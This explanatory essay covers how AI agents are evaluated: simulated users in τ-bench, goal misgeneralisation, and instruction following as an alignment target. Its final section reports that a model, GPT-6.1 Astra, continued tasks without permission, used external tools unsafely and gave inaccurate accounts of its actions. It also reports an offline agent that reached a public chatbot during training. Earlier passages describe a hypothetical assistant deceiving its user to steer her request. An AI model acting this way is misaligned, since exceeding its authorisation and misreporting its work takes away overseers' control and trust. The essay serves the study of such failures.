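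Tests of longer conversations often use simulated users. In τ-bench, a widely used example, an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop. The simulated user receives a written description of what the customer wants, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

The choice of simulated user affects the score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same GPT-4o-based agent throughout *Lost in Simulation*, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

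They then gave 18 of these tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Some of this difference is probably chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>). On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with American participants, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference.

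Testing with a single simulated user can also hide differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulation predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people and 31 simulated users attempted the same 165 τ-bench tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The table shows how GPT-4o's messages differed from people's when it played the customer.

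| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues argue that the simulated users made the tasks easier by giving all the details at the start and cooperating when the agent made mistakes.

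People also often disagreed with the program's scoring. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Neither judgement is clearly correct. τ-bench has known faults in its tasks and scoring, but someone playing a customer may also overlook a wrong flight date because the booking isn't real.

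### Models trained to imitate users

Most simulated users are assistants prompted to act as users, and they can keep an assistant's habits. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this with conversations in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it does not know and asks the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time.

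Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of conversations in WildChat. In the same test, it tried to answer only about 6% of the time. Its opening messages were about as varied as people's. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and coding problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same problems. UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the necessary information than GPT-4o, and it often added demands not in the task. A simulated user that leaves out part of a maths problem will lower the assistant's score whether or not real users do the same.

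Zhou and colleagues' later comparison adds to this doubt. On their 100-point index of resemblance to people, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and the best general-purpose model 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Success rates were lower with it and three other specialised models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in playing complex roles. A better prompt is not an easy remedy either. In a small trial, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 when the researchers told it to behave more like the people in their study.

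A simulated user can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then checking the main conclusions with people on a smaller set of tasks. Their participants were also playing a role, with an intent that someone else had written. People with real requests may not know exactly what they want until they see what the agent has done, and neither comparison tested that.

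### When a different goal passes the same tests

Even a perfect record with real users would not prove that an agent is trying to do what they want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided obstacles well, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

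This is an example of goal misgeneralisation. The reward in CoinRun was correct, because the agent earned points only for the coin. But the training levels did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level. Robots that complete familiar tasks while ignoring their instructions have a similar problem.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case involving Gopher, a DeepMind language model. The researchers gave it ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities, such as *j* + *o* − 6, in which the model asked the user for both values and then gave the answer. When they asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before answering, although its prompt said to answer once all the values were known. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. A developer who trained an agent only on requests that needed a clarifying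 question might also find that it asked unnecessary ones.

More tests of the same kind will not separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the test = odds before × *P*(result | intended goal) / *P*(result | other goal)

If the coin is at the end of the level, an agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to reach the end will get the same result. Even a million such levels therefore won't change the odds that an agent has the intended goal of getting the coin rather than the other one. To tell the goals apart, a tester needs situations in which they lead to different actions.

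The tester also needs to know how often an agent pursuing the wrong goal would succeed by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right got it in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from avoiding hazards better rather than from seeking the coin. Levels in which the route to the end never touches the coin would give clearer evidence.

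Examining an agent's internal state can also help show what it is pursuing. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied a CoinRun agent and found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the agent could not have been aiming for the coin. But an agent that does represent what its user wants may still be pursuing something else.

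Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This remedy is harder to apply to an assistant, because the developer must first think of the goal it might have learned instead of the intended one. One possibility is winning the user's approval, which usually requires doing what the user wants. A tester could tell these two goals apart by giving the assistant tasks where a faulty result looks good, then checking whether it reports the fault.

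These examples show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Instruction following as an alignment target

Researchers also disagree about what developers should test for. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do", a definition he had proposed in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). By this definition, an agent that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its user wants them is still aligned. Christiano excludes such mistakes because he considers them less urgent and expects them to need different solutions.

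A test that scores only results would count the apples as a failure and give full marks to an agent that bought the right fruit for the wrong reason. An agent might also try to do what the user wants because it shares the user's values or, like a hired worker, because it gets something in return. Agents with these different motives could behave identically until the reward for cooperating disappears.

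Seth Herd's 2024 post *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues for a similar target. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. One reason to favour instruction following is that the agent should stop when told to, so users can correct mistakes as they go. An agent that acts on its own copy of human values could do lasting harm if the copy is wrong. The developer of an instruction-following agent also doesn't need a complete account of human values.

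Critics can object that instructions conflict. A customer may demand a refund from an airline's agent when the airline's policy forbids it. The developer can decide that the policy takes priority, but when two colleagues share a calendar, neither one's instructions obviously come first. Shared values would not remove this difficulty, because people's values also conflict.

Another objection is that an obedient agent will help with harmful requests. Shah and colleagues discuss a case in which InstructGPT gave a detailed answer about how to steal from a grocery store. They suggest the model may have learned to be informative from mostly harmless questions, where being informative was always right. But its labellers had been told to put helpfulness first, so training may have rewarded such answers directly. Supporters of instruction following can reply that a developer's standing instructions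 should overrule the user's. Someone then has to decide what to forbid, which is a question about values, though a narrower one than deciding everything an agent should care about.

An agent may also obey the user's literal words and miss the intent. The usual solution proposed is for the agent to follow what the user means and check when it is unsure. This goal is more sensible but harder to achieve, because the agent can misjudge what the user means. It could even decide that a user who says "stop" doesn't mean it, so a developer might want the agent to take that command literally.

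Even perfect obedience does little to protect users if the agent influences what they ask for. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for its user. When she asks for a video call instead, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease, and she agrees to the restaurant. The booking follows her final instruction, but she gave that instruction only because the assistant misled her.

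### Misunderstanding and disregarding an instruction

An agent can take the same unauthorised action because it misunderstands what the user wants or allows, or because it has the right information but disregards the instruction. These two failures call for different remedies.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and used external tools when doing so would be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

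The model had also improved on what Jain called "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain, developers have to balance keeping a model within its limits against making it persist when it meets obstacles. A test that measured only completed tasks could therefore reward the behaviour that worried OpenAI.

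OpenAI confirmed its decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra before launch but gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. A different model was involved in an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training.

The reported behaviour could come from either kind of error. A model might wrongly infer that permission to fix a program includes permission to install new software, or it might recognise the limit and install the software anyway. Its inaccurate reports make the second explanation more plausible, because an agent that thought it had permission would have less reason to hide what it did. But the reports aren't conclusive, because language models also make mistakes when describing their own actions.

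A tester could investigate why an agent breaks an instruction by changing one thing at a time. Suppose an agent is told to use only the company's own search tool, but it uses an outside service in 2% of runs when the tool works and 30% when the tool fails. The instruction is the same in both cases, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the difference. The agent might have thought the rule applied only while the tool was working. To check, the tester could add "even if it fails, in which case stop and tell me" to the instruction. If the rate dropped to nearly zero, the agent had probably misunderstood the rule, and clearer instructions would help. If the rate stayed near 30% and the agent could correctly state the rule when asked, it was probably disregarding the instruction, and the developer would need to change the training or block access to outside services.
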